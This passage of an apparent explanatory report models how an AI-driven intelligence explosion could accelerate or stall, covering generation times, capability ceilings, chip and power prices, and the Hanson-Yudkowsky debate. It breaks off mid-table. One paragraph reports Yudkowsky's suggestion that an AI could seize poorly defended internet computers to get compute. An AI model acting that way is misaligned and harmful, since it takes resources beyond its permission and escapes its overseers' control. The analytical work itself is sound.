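Suppose every extra centimetre of reach brings two new apples within range, and each apple adds 0.6 centimetres to the next generation's reach. Each centimetre gained then leads to another 1.2, so a gain of 10 centimetres is followed by gains of 12, then 14.4, and so on. If there are only 1.5 new apples per centimetre, each centimetre leads to only 0.9 more. The gains then shrink from 10 to 9 to 8.1, and never total more than a metre. Growing gains can start to shrink partway up the tree, because a dense band of easy improvements might have a sparse one above it.

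An agent's reach in Cunningham and Shetty's model plays much the same role as capability in Tadepalli's. Cunningham and Shetty leave out efficiency because they assume that there are always plenty of agents. Tadepalli criticises this, and if his estimates are right, efficiency is the condition more likely to fail.

But the assumption is reasonable for the early stages. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI reaches expert level at today's running costs, a single leading company's compute could support the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. Such companies employ thousands of people, so there would be roughly 1,000 AI researchers for every human one. With half of tasks automated, a lab with that ratio would be at 5.8 times the human-only level. The maximum at that level of automation is 5.9, so only automating more tasks would help much. With 99% of tasks automated, the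 same lab would be at 959 times the human-only level, out of a possible 134,000, and would be held back by a shortage of AI labour.

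## How quickly could each round of improvement follow the last?

A lab has to finish a better model before that model can help build the next, even if the lab has a thousand AIs doing research for every human researcher. The time from one improved system to the next is the *generation time*.

Chalmers's proof doesn't specify how long a generation takes. If every generation brings the same 10% gain and takes the same time, growth is only exponential. Capability doubles about every seven months if a generation takes one month, and about every 44 months if it takes six. For the growth rate to rise, the gains have to get bigger or the generations shorter. Ord shows that these changes have very different effects.

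### Rounds that get shorter

Suppose AI systems do the research that makes computers faster. When computers double in speed, the AI researchers running on them also double in speed, so the next doubling takes half as long. If the first takes two years, the second takes one year, the third six months, and so on. The total approaches four years, so infinitely many doublings fit into that time.

This is Ord's simplified version of a model from the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*. The original is slower and includes a budget. In 1985 the cost of computing power halved about every four years, and Solomonoff assumed that the rate of decline was proportional to the number of computer scientists, human or artificial. If AI doubled that number, the cost would halve every two years. His equations are

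dc/dt = R x and d(ln x)/dt = k c

Here *c* is the size of the computer science community, *x* is how much computing power a dollar buys, and *R* is the rate of spending on AI researchers. Both *c* and *x* start at 1, and *k* is set to give the four-year halving time. If *R* is 1, a year's spending at the starting price buys as much research ability as the whole human community has.

In Solomonoff's model, *c* becomes infinite after 4.62 years if *R* is 1, 11.11 years if it is 0.1, and 21.51 years if it is 0.01. Cutting the budget a hundredfold therefore makes the wait less than five times as long, because computing keeps getting cheaper. But the model leaves out the diminishing returns that chip research has had. Solomonoff didn't expect anything to become infinite. He wrote that infinities in science usually mean the equations no longer hold, and predicted only that the community would grow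 at least 100-fold in about 11 years.

The roboticist Hans Moravec later found that machines don't have to double in speed each round for the total time to stay finite. If the *n*th generation is *n*² times as fast as the first, the rounds take 1 year, 1/4 of a year, 1/9 of a year and so on, and all of them together take less than 1.65 years. If it is only *n* times as fast, the rounds take 1 year, 1/2 of a year, 1/3 of a year and so on. The first thousand rounds then take 7.5 years and the first million take 14.4, and the total grows without limit.

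### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

Much the same threshold appears in models where AI improves continuously instead of in rounds. Suppose capability *A* improves at a rate *f*(*A*), which depends only on how high *A* already is. A small gain d*A* then takes a time of d*A*/*f*(*A*), so the time needed to go from the starting level *A*₀ to infinity is

t* = ∫ dA / f(A), from A₀ to ∞

Growth is singular if this total is finite and *f*(*A*) stays above zero. Ord calls the first requirement the blow-up condition. The table shows how long each doubling takes under four rules, starting from *A* = 2. Time is in arbitrary units, and logarithms are natural.

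| Rate of improvement | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth | All doublings together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | no limit |
| A log A | 0.69 | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.22 | no limit |
| A (log A)² | 0.72 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 1.44 |
| A² | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.50 |

In the second row, each doubling takes less time than the one before, so growth is faster than exponential. But the doubling times shrink too slowly to add up to a finite total, so capability remains finite at every date. It passes 1,000 after 2.3 units of time, a million after 3.0 and 10³⁰ after 4.6.

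Ord describes one way that growth could be faster than exponential without becoming singular (reaching infinity in finite time), which economists' usual equation rules out. If *A* researchers learn from one another, and this makes each one's productivity proportional to log *A*, their total rate of research is proportional to *A* log *A*. He admits that the range between exponential and singular growth is narrow in this model, and that ideas getting harder to find could easily push growth out of it. The range becomes much wider once the model includes the time each round of improvement takes.

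### Two conditions for infinity

Let T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on be the generation times, and let ΔA₁, ΔA₂, ΔA₃ and so on be the gains in capability. Ord proves that growth is singular exactly when both of these hold:

1. The generation times add up to a finite total.
2. The gains add up to an infinite total.

Capability can become infinite by a given date only if infinitely many rounds of improvement fit before then and their gains add up without limit. If only finitely many rounds fit, capability stays finite, assuming each round adds a finite amount. Capability also never rises above some fixed level if the gains have a finite total, however many rounds there are.

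Meeting one condition by a wide margin can't make up for failing the other. In one of Ord's examples, the rounds take 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and each multiplies capability by 2^A. Capability grows extraordinarily fast but never becomes infinite, because the rounds don't shorten quickly enough. In his other example, the *n*th round takes 1/*n*^1.01 and adds only 1/*n* to capability. Capability still becomes infinite at a finite date, although each round adds less than the last.

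Doubling time, a more familiar measure, hides this difference. Suppose every round takes six months, and successive rounds multiply capability by 2, 4, 16 and 256. The average doubling time within each round falls from six months to three, then to 1.5 and 0.75. It approaches zero, but after two years there have still been only four rounds, and capability has grown by a large but finite factor of 32,768.

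Li, Gao and colleagues reach a similar result in *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026), using the Jones equation. In their version, better software adds to the research workforce only after a fixed deployment delay. They prove that any fixed delay prevents a singularity, however high the returns to research, *r*.

With the values that Chan and colleagues use and a three-month delay, the logarithm of efficiency eventually doubles about every 6.4 months. At that pace, software efficiency would rise from a thousand times its starting level to a million times in 6.4 months, and to a trillion times in another 6.4. A delay can therefore prevent efficiency from becoming infinite in a finite time and still leave progress far too fast for people to follow.

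The proof covers only models in which every improvement comes after a delay. Adding a second loop with no delay might make a singularity possible again. Ord considers a very fast loop of this kind, in which an AI agent repeatedly redesigns its own scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions. He expects such a loop to run out of improvements quickly if the underlying model stays the same.

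Li and colleagues also study what happens when improvements arrive at random times. With no delay, and improvements of 1% each, the 90% range for the date of the singularity is 15.5 to 17.9 months. If each improvement instead doubles efficiency, the range is 10 to 32 months, and with tenfold improvements it is 7 to 57. The date is therefore much less certain if progress depends on a few big discoveries.

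### What a minimum generation time does

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Suppose that they have a floor of one month, that capability doubles in every round, and that the first four rounds take 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months. Capability is then 16 times its starting level after 22.5 months. Halving the time again would go below the floor, so each later round takes one month and capability grows exponentially, doubling every month. The table compares this case with no floor and with a floor of three months.

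| Months since the start | No floor | One-month floor | Three-month floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 18 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 21 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 22.5 | 16 | 16 | 8 |
| 24 | infinite | 32 | 16 |
| 36 | – | 131,072 | 256 |

The three cases are identical for the first 21 months, so the early acceleration does not show where the floor is. By the end of the third year, a one-month floor gives about 500 times as much capability as a three-month floor.

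The effect of a floor on the time per round also depends on how much each round improves capability. If each round added a fixed amount instead of doubling capability, growth would eventually become linear. If the percentage gain kept rising from round to round, growth would stay faster than exponential even with the floor.

### How long a generation takes now

How long each round of improvement takes depends greatly on what is being improved. According to Ord, redesigning a scaffold can take seconds, designing better pretraining takes months, and designing a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, which prints the finest patterns on today's chips, would take decades. He gives no figures for two other kinds of improvement, designing better chips for existing factories and having an AI fine-tune its own weights after pretraining.

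A company can run several of these loops at once. The fast loops improve only part of the system, so they may soon depend on progress in the slow ones. A software intelligence explosion doesn't require new chips, so the most important delay is the time needed to train a model.

Tom Davidson wrote in Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that, as of March 2025, training a leading model took about three months, but the gap between leading models was one to two years. Most of that gap was therefore spent on things other than the final training run, and faster research could have shortened it a lot before training time became the limit.

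Training time can fall too. If a training method becomes twice as efficient, a company can train a smarter model in the same time or an equally smart one in half the time. Eth and Davidson suggest shortening training as a way to keep progress accelerating with fixed compute, but an efficiency gain used this way can't also make the model smarter.

Davidson's central estimate is that software has to double in efficiency about five times before the pace of software progress doubles. If training also has to become twice as fast, that requires a sixth doubling, so acceleration takes about 20% longer. In a more extreme case, where a single doubling of efficiency would otherwise double the pace, the extra doubling has a much larger effect because it raises the requirement from one to two.

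This assumes that companies gradually shorten their training runs as research speeds up. So far, training runs have been getting longer, so Davidson also built a spreadsheet model in which AI suddenly takes over all of AI research while training runs are still long. Software progress starts at about ten times its early-2025 speed, and the model calculates the time until capability becomes infinite.

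| Efficiency doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | With retraining, first run of 30 days | With retraining, first run of 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

In what he presents as a rough note, Davidson concludes that an explosion in less than ten months is unlikely unless training runs become shorter first or AI systems improve a lot through methods that don't need a new model. The model with retraining also treats training as continuous, so each gain feeds straight back into research. Ord's theorem implies that if each generation takes some minimum time, no entry in the table would be finite, so the entries are better read as estimates of how much retraining slows progress than as dates.

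Other parts of a generation may be harder to shorten. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) points out that a larger gain in one generation doesn't necessarily make the next one quicker, and lists the rising cost of validation among the possible limits on growth. If each new model needs more testing before its developers will trust it with research, generations could get longer even as the research gets faster.

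Both of Ord's conditions concern every future round, so measurements over a limited period can't confirm or rule out a singularity. An *r* above 1 is evidence for acceleration, but the prospects also depend on how far and how quickly generation times can fall. Ord suggests requiring leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and the reinforcement learning that follows it.

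### Which measure becomes infinite?

Whether growth counts as faster than exponential depends on the scale used to measure it. Under the *A* log *A* rule, *A* grows faster than exponentially, log *A* grows exponentially, and log log *A* grows linearly, although all three describe the same machines.

Whether growth is singular depends much less on the capability scale. Ord calls two measures *similar* if, whenever either grows without bound, the other does too, as with a quantity and its logarithm. Researchers looking for a singularity don't need to choose between similar measures. Generation times don't depend on the scale at all, because they are measured in months.

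Some measures are different. Suppose an AI system fails at one kind of task 4% of the time, and its failure rate falls by one percentage point a month.

| Month | Tasks completed correctly | Average number of tasks per failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96% | 25 |
| 1 | 97% | 33 |
| 2 | 98% | 50 |
| 3 | 99% | 100 |
| 4 | 100% | infinite |

The second measure becomes infinite after four monthly rounds, even though the rounds never get shorter. This doesn't contradict Ord's theorem, because the theorem assumes that each round adds a finite amount, and here the last round adds an infinite amount. Ord calls this a coordinate singularity, a term from physics for an infinity that comes from the choice of scale.

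He makes the same point about METR's time horizons. An infinite horizon would mean that an AI system could do the kinds of task in METR's tests with perfect reliability, however long they were. The system might still be worse than people at learning from a few examples or coming up with original ideas. A time horizon also measures how long a task the AI can handle, not how fast it works, so an infinite horizon wouldn't necessarily shorten the next generation.

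Algorithmic efficiency could mislead us in a similar way. Recent progress has relied heavily on training with answers that a computer can check. Ord argues that even with unlimited effective compute, today's methods might not produce an AI that is good at tasks where nobody has a clear way to score the results. A singularity in efficiency could therefore end without producing an AI that is better than people at everything.

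### Ceilings and phases

Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden used Forethought's 2025 model to estimate how large and fast a software explosion would be. The model's main inputs are how much full automation speeds up software progress at first, the returns to research, and how far software is from its limits. They estimated about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress would happen in less than one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years' worth would. A year of progress means a year at the recent pace, including the gains from more compute.

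The estimated distance to the limits, 6 to 16 orders of magnitude, is one of the weakest inputs. It comes from interviews in which people guessed how much more efficient software could become than the brain, and from reviewers' comments on the results. In a later discussion, the author accepted that the true uncertainty is much wider than this range, and that a wider range would make very dramatic explosions more likely.

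Even when the generation time is known, how long growth lasts depends heavily on how high the ceiling is. In the example with a one-month floor, growth would stop after a little over three years if the ceiling were six orders of magnitude above the starting level, and after about six years if it were 16.

Ord lists several possible ceilings. The highest is the limit of intelligence itself. Even a perfect reasoner would have to do experiments to learn about the world, could lose at an unfair game, and might be unable to predict chaotic systems. Resources set a lower ceiling. Our solar system has only one of the galaxy's 200 billion stars, and expanding beyond it would be slow.

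The limits of particular technologies could stop progress well before it reaches the physical limits of computing. The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of those physical limits, and the best possible neural network may use its compute much less efficiently than some other kind of algorithm would.

Training data could be another limit, because people leave much of what they know unwritten. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* says that once AI surpasses people, it has to create better data than any that exists. The paper argues that this would slow an explosion but not stop it, and that reinforcement learning can already produce data of superhuman quality. The process might also stall earlier because of some weakness in the AI system that started it. Two intelligence explosions could therefore end at very different levels, and neither would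 have to come close to perfect rationality.

Ord describes a plausible course for an explosion that has both a minimum generation time and a ceiling:

- At first, people do all the research, and capability grows exponentially at the human pace.
- AI takes over more and more of the work, so generation times fall and growth is faster than exponential.
- Generation times reach their floor, and capability again grows exponentially, at a much higher rate.
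- Capability approaches its ceiling, and growth slows until it levels off.

He assumes that each round multiplies capability by about the same factor. The accelerating phase can then be a small part of the total rise. In the example with a one-month floor and a millionfold ceiling, it covers the first four doublings, and the other sixteen come at a steady rate of one per month.

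## What if chips, power and researchers become more expensive?

Inputs usually get expensive before they run out. An AI company that wants more chips has to outbid other buyers. If AI systems keep improving, every AI company will want more chips, electricity and engineers at the same time. Some of their extra spending will buy more of these inputs, and the rest will go toward higher prices.

Rising prices for chips, power and researchers could slow every round of AI improvement without stopping any of them. Much of the gain from better AI would then go to whoever owns the scarce inputs. Chalmers, by contrast, treated scarcity as something that might stop an intelligence explosion.

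### Who gets the gains

The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* describes an economy that produces only think-pieces and buildings. If AI makes writing 100 times as fast but doesn't speed up construction, the economy might only double in size, because think-pieces can't replace buildings.

If nobody changes jobs, an equal-weight production function with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.5 gives nearly the same answer, a 1.98-fold rise. Construction's share of income rises from half to 99%, though the builders work exactly as they did before, because buildings become more expensive relative to think-pieces. This is Baumol's cost disease again, also called the **Baumol effect**. Similarly, when factories and farms became more productive, televisions and food became relatively cheap, while healthcare and education took up more of people's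 budgets.

In AI research, thinking could correspond to writing and chips to construction. Suppose AI multiplies the supply of thinking by 1,000, the number of chips stays the same, and each input earns what it adds to research. The chip owners' share of research income then rises from 50% to 99.9% if σ, the elasticity of substitution between thinking and chips, is 0.5, but falls to 3% if σ is 2.

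An extra chip becomes more useful whether chips are complements or substitutes for thinking. The extra research it makes possible rises fourfold if σ is 0.5 and 16-fold if σ is 2, because a lab with that many researchers has more uses for a chip, even if they could manage without it. Chips should therefore get more expensive in both cases, unless research itself becomes less valuable.

### What ten times the money buys

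How much a bigger budget buys depends on the elasticity of supply, ε, which is the percentage by which producers increase output when the price rises by 1%. If the price *P* and the quantity *Q* both start at 1, then

Q = P^ε and spending = P × Q = P^(1+ε)

If spending on chips rises tenfold, the price rises by a factor of 10^(1/(1+ε)) and the quantity by 10^(ε/(1+ε)).

| Elasticity of supply | Price | Quantity | Share of spending that is rent |
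|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 times | unchanged | 100% |
| 0.25 | 6.3 times | 1.6 times | 80% |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 3.2 times | 50% |
| 4 | 1.6 times | 6.3 times | 20% |

Rent here means the part of the payment above the lowest amount for which producers would have supplied the same chips.

Rising prices weaken any feedback loop that depends on spending. If AI revenue doubles and companies double their spending on chips, they get 41% more chips when the price elasticity of chip supply is 1, and only 15% more when it is 0.25.

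These figures are for a whole industry. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a single company can grow and buy more chips without raising their price much. Suppose a company accounts for 1% of all chip spending, the elasticity is 0.25, and everyone else's budget stays the same. If the company spends ten times as much, the price rises by 7%, and it gets 9.3 times as many chips. Most of the extra chips come from other buyers, who end up with 7% fewer, because total supply grows by less than 2%.

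If the company starts with 30% of the market, the price of chips nearly triples and it gets only 3.5 times as many. So we can't infer from a small company's experience what would happen if the whole industry tried to expand in the same way.

### Supply takes time

Chip makers can do little within a few months except run their existing factories harder, so a higher price mostly affects who gets the chips. Over several years, the extra revenue pays for new factories.

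Similarly, existing power stations can run for more hours, but a new station needs a site, equipment and a grid connection. Cheap electricity elsewhere in the country doesn't help a data centre if the lines can't carry it there.

A company can poach a rival's researcher in weeks, but this doesn't increase the industry's total. Training a new researcher takes years, though people from neighbouring fields can switch sooner. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that total staff at leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025, so these companies were able to recruit quickly from outside. AI could also hold down pay for tasks it can do and raise pay for tasks it can't.

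Suppose the elasticity of chip supply is 0.25 in the first year and 4 after five years. A one-off tenfold rise in spending first buys 1.6 times as many chips at 6.3 times the price. Five years later, it buys 6.3 times as many at 1.6 times the price. A software explosion that took less than a year would be over before new factories opened, so short-run prices would apply throughout. A slower explosion would give suppliers time to expand production.

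Suppliers can also build ahead if they expect demand to grow. *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) reports that the chip company Nvidia's commitments to suppliers and customers had reached $540 billion by November 2026. But suppliers will build for an intelligence explosion only if they believe one is coming.

### Hanson's case against a single winner

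The economist Robin Hanson doubted, for a broader reason, that one AI project could outgrow everyone else. He debated this with Yudkowsky in blog posts in 2008, later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013).

Hanson imagines a company called UberTool, whose tools are good at improving one another. It plans to keep the improvements to itself until its costs are low enough for it to enter and dominate most industries. He points out that tools have always helped people improve other tools. Bursts of mutual improvement usually run out quickly, and he counts no more than three in human history that substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

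Hanson's real-world example is Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that people could use computers to create a rapidly improving set of tools. By 1968 his team was demonstrating the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Hanson asks whether this was a perfect opportunity for UberTool's plan. Yet Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team dispersed. Hanson doubts that a glimpse of modern computers would have helped Engelbart much, because good tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually build up in a large community of toolmakers and users.

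Hanson also lists factors that determine how far the best competitor can pull ahead. One is interdependence, since when firms need inputs from each other, the winner's suppliers gain too. This is close to the objection about input prices, because a supplier can collect its share of the gains by charging more.

Yudkowsky replies that Hanson's list lacks "recursivity", meaning how quickly a competitor's output becomes one of its inputs or changes its own structure. He thinks recursivity and the way advantages accumulate explain why human brains took over and Engelbart didn't. Engelbart's tools helped his team work, but the people stayed the same. When an AI system designs a better one, the new system can take over the design work.

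Hanson wasn't sure he understood recursivity and didn't see why AI systems would accumulate more of an advantage than teams of people with tools. Yudkowsky raised the possibility that an AI could take over poorly defended computers on the internet and then defend them against other AIs. Chip prices would matter much less to an AI that stole its computing power.

Yudkowsky's reply is strong for software. If an AI system finds a better way to train models, the company can use it at once without paying a supplier. Hanson's point about small insights is also much weaker if one company can run millions of AI researchers, because the company could then contain the community that Engelbart lacked.

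The reply is much weaker for anything the company has to buy. A better chip design adds no computing power until someone manufactures the chip, and the manufacturer can charge for that. In 2026, leading AI companies still depended on outside suppliers for chips, power and money, which fits Hanson's view better. That could change if software alone were enough, or if one company owned the whole supply chain.

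### Why spending isn't the same as effort

If prices are changing, we can't use a company's research budget to measure how much research it does. Cunningham and colleagues split the growth in spending into two parts:

growth in spending = growth in input prices + growth in input quantities

These growth rates add up because they are logarithmic. Each is an average across inputs, weighted by their shares of spending. Only the growth in quantities measures extra research effort.

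Suppose a lab spends $50 million on staff and $50 million on compute. Over the next year it doubles its staff and triples its compute, while wages rise by 20%. With equal weights on staff and compute, its research effort rises to √(2 × 3) ≈ 2.45 times its original level. How much its spending rises depends on the price of compute.

| | Compute gets 30% cheaper | Compute gets 30% more expensive |
|---|---|---|
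| Spending on staff | $120 million | $120 million |
| Spending on compute | $105 million | $195 million |
| Rise in total spending | 2.25 times | 3.15 times |
| Rise in research effort | 2.45 times | 2.45 times |
| Returns to research, *r*, calculated from spending | 1.35 | 0.96 |
| Returns to research, *r*, calculated from effort | 1.23 | 1.23 |

The last two rows give the growth rate of software efficiency, assuming it triples over the year, divided by the growth rate of spending or effort. The lab does the same research and makes the same progress in both columns, but using the dollar figures would put *r* above the threshold of 1 in the first column and below it in the second.

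Statisticians normally use a price index to adjust spending for price changes. Cunningham and colleagues say no ready-made index fits AI research, because compute prices have fallen rapidly and wages haven't. They suggest that AI companies publish their own index. They avoid the problem in their estimate of *r* by using growth in staff and chips instead of growth in spending.

Suppliers' revenue is hard to interpret for the same reason. Nvidia reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter that ended in October 2026, 110% more than a year earlier. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the total computing power of the world's AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. If Nvidia's sales of computing power grew at that rate, the average price of a unit of computing power fell by about a third while Nvidia's revenue more than doubled. This calculation is rough, because the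 estimate also covers other companies' chips and may be for a different twelve months.

### What inputs cost in late 2026

The evidence on chip prices is mixed. On Nvidia's November 2026 earnings call, interim chief executive Colette Kress said that customers were renewing long leases on Hopper chips, an older generation, at up to twice the original price. Eastmoney's *直击英伟达财报电话会 Token降价、旧芯片涨租* (2026) reports this and adds that the price users pay for each unit of AI use was still falling. The cloud company Nebius raised its on-demand rates for four kinds of Nvidia chip by 17% to 21% from 1 October, according to Scott's *Nebius (NASDAQ: NBIS) Hikes AI Compute Prices* (2026).

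However, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden excess of supply. Rental rates might have fallen after the autumn increases, or risen for some customers and contracts while falling for others. Kress also had an interest in showing that demand was strong, and "up to twice" describes the most expensive renewals rather than the average.

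TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion* (2026) gives Nvidia's gross margin as 74.8%, so about three quarters of its revenue was left after the direct cost of what it sold. The Baumol effect predicts a high margin for the owner of a scarce input, but a company can also have one because it has few rivals. Nvidia also has to pay for research and other overheads out of this margin. Shilov reports that rising costs had led Nvidia to revise its pricing strategy for the 2028 financial year.

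Some of the upward pressure on power prices came from outside AI. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) says energy prices had risen since July because of the conflict in the Middle East. An AI company then has to pay more for electricity even if its own demand doesn't affect the price.

Pay is less well documented. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing models. If so, doubling their pay would raise the total cost by about a third, while doubling the price of everything else would raise it by about two thirds. Companies publish headcounts more often than researchers' pay, so it's hard to tell how much of any rise in staff spending comes from hiring and how much from higher pay.

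Anthropic's stock-market filing of 2 November 2026 describes one buyer in more detail. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports the main figures.

| | Second quarter of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Operating expenses | $10.6 billion | $17.5 billion |
| Operating result | $974 million profit | $567 million loss |
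| Adjusted operating margin | 19% | 15% |

Anthropic blamed the loss mainly on compute bought on short-term contracts, which "currently costs significantly more" than compute from its long-term deals. This illustrates the difference between short-run and long-run supply, since a company that needs chips now pays more than one that can wait for new data centres.

The loss also included $2 billion of charges for a programme that matches employees' donations. Without them, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. The adjusted margin excludes those charges and stock-based pay, so it is a better guide to the effect of compute prices. It fell by four percentage points, or about $0.7 billion on the quarter's revenue, largely because of the expensive short-term compute. Anthropic's revenue still grew by 47% in three months.

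Anthropic has committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on compute and infrastructure, to get cheaper capacity. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) adds that this total excludes a further $150 billion to $175 billion of estimated compute payments. The $895 billion is about 13 years of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate, or two years of Nvidia's data-centre sales. Anthropic will spread the payments over years and won't spend all of them on chips, but a buyer this large can hardly expand without affecting prices. If rental rates keep falling, Anthropic may also have committed to paying too much.

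### The price of money

Few companies can pay for data centres out of current profits, so the cost of capital matters too. The Bank of England warned in November 2026 that the financing of AI was "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", and that stress in one part of the financial system was becoming more likely to spread to another. Financing can be circular when, for example, a chip maker funds customers who then buy its chips. Some of the demand for chips then depends on the seller's own finances.

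The Bank of England estimates that the largest cloud companies will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). That is over twice as much as in 2025 and about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings. The Bank puts these companies' total debts and off-balance-sheet commitments at more than $4 trillion.

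The Bank of England says AI investment may be pushing up real interest rates around the world, which would make borrowing more expensive for everyone. But it attributes the recent rise in the UK government's borrowing costs mainly to energy prices and resilient growth, which led investors to expect higher interest rates from the Bank.

Higher interest rates raise the cost of some inputs much more than others. Suppose a company repays a loan in equal yearly instalments and the interest rate rises from 5% to 7%. If the loan pays for chips over five years, each instalment rises by about 6%. If it pays for a power station over 30 years, each instalment rises by 24%. Expensive capital could therefore limit the supply of power more than the supply of chips, which are of little use without power.

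A sudden loss of confidence among lenders would be worse than a gradual rise in interest rates. Lenders could refuse to finance new data centres at any rate AI companies could afford, and the supply of compute would stop growing just when AI systems needed more. Existing data centres would remain, however, and might become cheaper to rent.

### Can AI outrun its own costs?

Chips can get more expensive while computation gets cheaper. If a new chip costs twice as much as the old one and does four times as much work, the price of each calculation halves. Much of the long fall in compute prices came from improvements like this. The Hopper leases are different because the chip hasn't changed, so when its rent doubles, the computation it does also becomes more expensive, at least for customers who can't get newer chips.

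Better software can offset higher prices without any new chips. If spending rises tenfold and the elasticity of supply is 0.25, a company gets only 1.6 times as many chips. But if its software also becomes three times as efficient, it can do 4.8 times as much computing work as before. This is the strongest reply to the objection, though it depends on software continuing to improve when the supply of chips grows slowly.

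Software gains can also raise the price of chips. Suppose software doubles the AI work each chip can do, and the number of chips stays the same.

- If a 1% fall in the price of AI work leads customers to buy 2% more of it, the price of the work falls by 29% and each chip earns 41% more.
- If they buy only 0.5% more, the price of the work falls by 75% and each chip earns half as much.

The first case would explain how AI use could get cheaper while the rent on old chips went up. It also means an AI company can't keep all the benefit of its software, because once its rivals have similar software, the companies will all bid more for the same chips.

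Higher prices also matter less if revenue rises faster. Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose about twelvefold in a year, from $1.4 billion to $17 billion. But if the whole industry's spending on chips rose twelvefold, it would get only 3.5 times as many chips with a supply elasticity of 1, and 1.6 times as many with an elasticity of 0.25. Revenue growth at that pace is also hard to maintain. Nolan reports that Anthropic's growth had slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, and that price cuts on new models and contractual discounts had reduced its revenue by about $600 million. To keep outbidding one another for chips, AI companies need customers whose incomes are growing or who are willing to spend a larger share of their income on AI.

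## Can growth in the wider economy sustain the process?

If the whole economy grew along with AI, customers could keep paying AI companies more without spending a larger share of their income. In this economic feedback loop, extra output would pay for more chips, the chips would run more AI workers, and those workers would produce more output. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the loop can work for a whole country, where output means GDP, or for a single AI company, where it means revenue. Growth also generates more data, which helps improve AI.

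The human population once grew through a similar loop, the one Jones used to explain why technology kept improving. The population was about 200 million in the year 0 and took 1,100 years to double. The next four doublings took 660, 140, 60 and 40 years (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025, *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*). The loop has since broken because richer people now tend to have fewer children.

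The number of machines still grows with output, since twice the investment buys roughly twice as many machines unless their price rises. But most machines need people to work with them, so a factory with twice the equipment and the same staff doesn't produce twice as much. In their review *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023, revised 2025) work out what changes if machines can do all the work. Suppose each machine produces enough in a year to buy half of another one, and its owner spends 40% of that on new machines. Ignoring wear and tear, the number of machines and the economy then grow by 20% a year without any new technology. If technology improves too, the growth rate keeps rising.

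### Four steps to an explosion

Partial automation might be enough to produce explosive growth, meaning growth that is faster than exponential. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek calculate how much automation it would take. They build their model in four steps.

The analysis starts with diminishing returns in a single technology. Once AI does the research, each gain leads to another *r* times as large, so progress accelerates only if *r* is above the familiar threshold of 1.

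Next come spillovers between software and hardware. The amount of AI labour is a product of three things:

AI labour = software efficiency × hardware efficiency × investment in chips

Hardware efficiency is how much computing a given investment buys. Better software and better hardware each provide more AI researchers, who can work on improving both. Suppose 1% more AI labour eventually improves software by 0.6% and hardware by 0.5%. Neither could keep accelerating alone, but together they raise AI labour by about 1.1%, so the next round improves software by 0.66% and hardware by 0.55%. Each later round is 10% larger than the one before.

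With more sectors, we can put these effects in a matrix that shows how strongly progress in each sector speeds up progress in every other. If we pass any initial improvement through the matrix many times, the mix settles into fixed proportions, which in the example are six parts software to five parts hardware. Each later round then multiplies the improvement in every sector by the same number, here 1.1. This number is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix, and it measures the combined strength of all the loops. If it is above 1, each round is larger than the last, even if no sector could manage that alone. If it is below 1, the rounds shrink, and lasting growth has to come from outside, for example from a growing population.

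The third step adds the economic feedback loop. More AI labour raises output, and part of the extra output buys more chips and ordinary capital, such as buildings and vehicles. If ordinary capital accounts for 40% of output and labour for 60%, a 1% rise in output pays for 1% more capital, which adds 0.4% to output. That pays for 0.4% more capital, which adds another 0.16%, and so on. In total, output rises by 1/0.6 ≈ 1.67%.

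The final step is automation. If AI can do only a tenth of the tasks in a sector, 1% more AI labour has a tenth of the effect there. With estimates of past returns to research, growth is then explosive if

1 × software + 5 × hardware + 0.53 × general research + 1 × production > 1

Each name stands for the share of that sector's tasks that AI has automated. The weights on software and hardware are their returns to research. General research covers all other technology, for which Bloom and colleagues' economy-wide estimate of *r* is about 0.32. Multiplying by 1.67 gives 0.53. In production, 1% more labour raises output by 0.6%, and multiplying by 1.67 gives 1.

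The table shows what each sector contributes in two cases.

| | AI does 13% of tasks in every sector | AI does all software research and 5% of tasks elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Software research | 0.13 | 1.00 |
| Hardware research | 0.65 | 0.25 |
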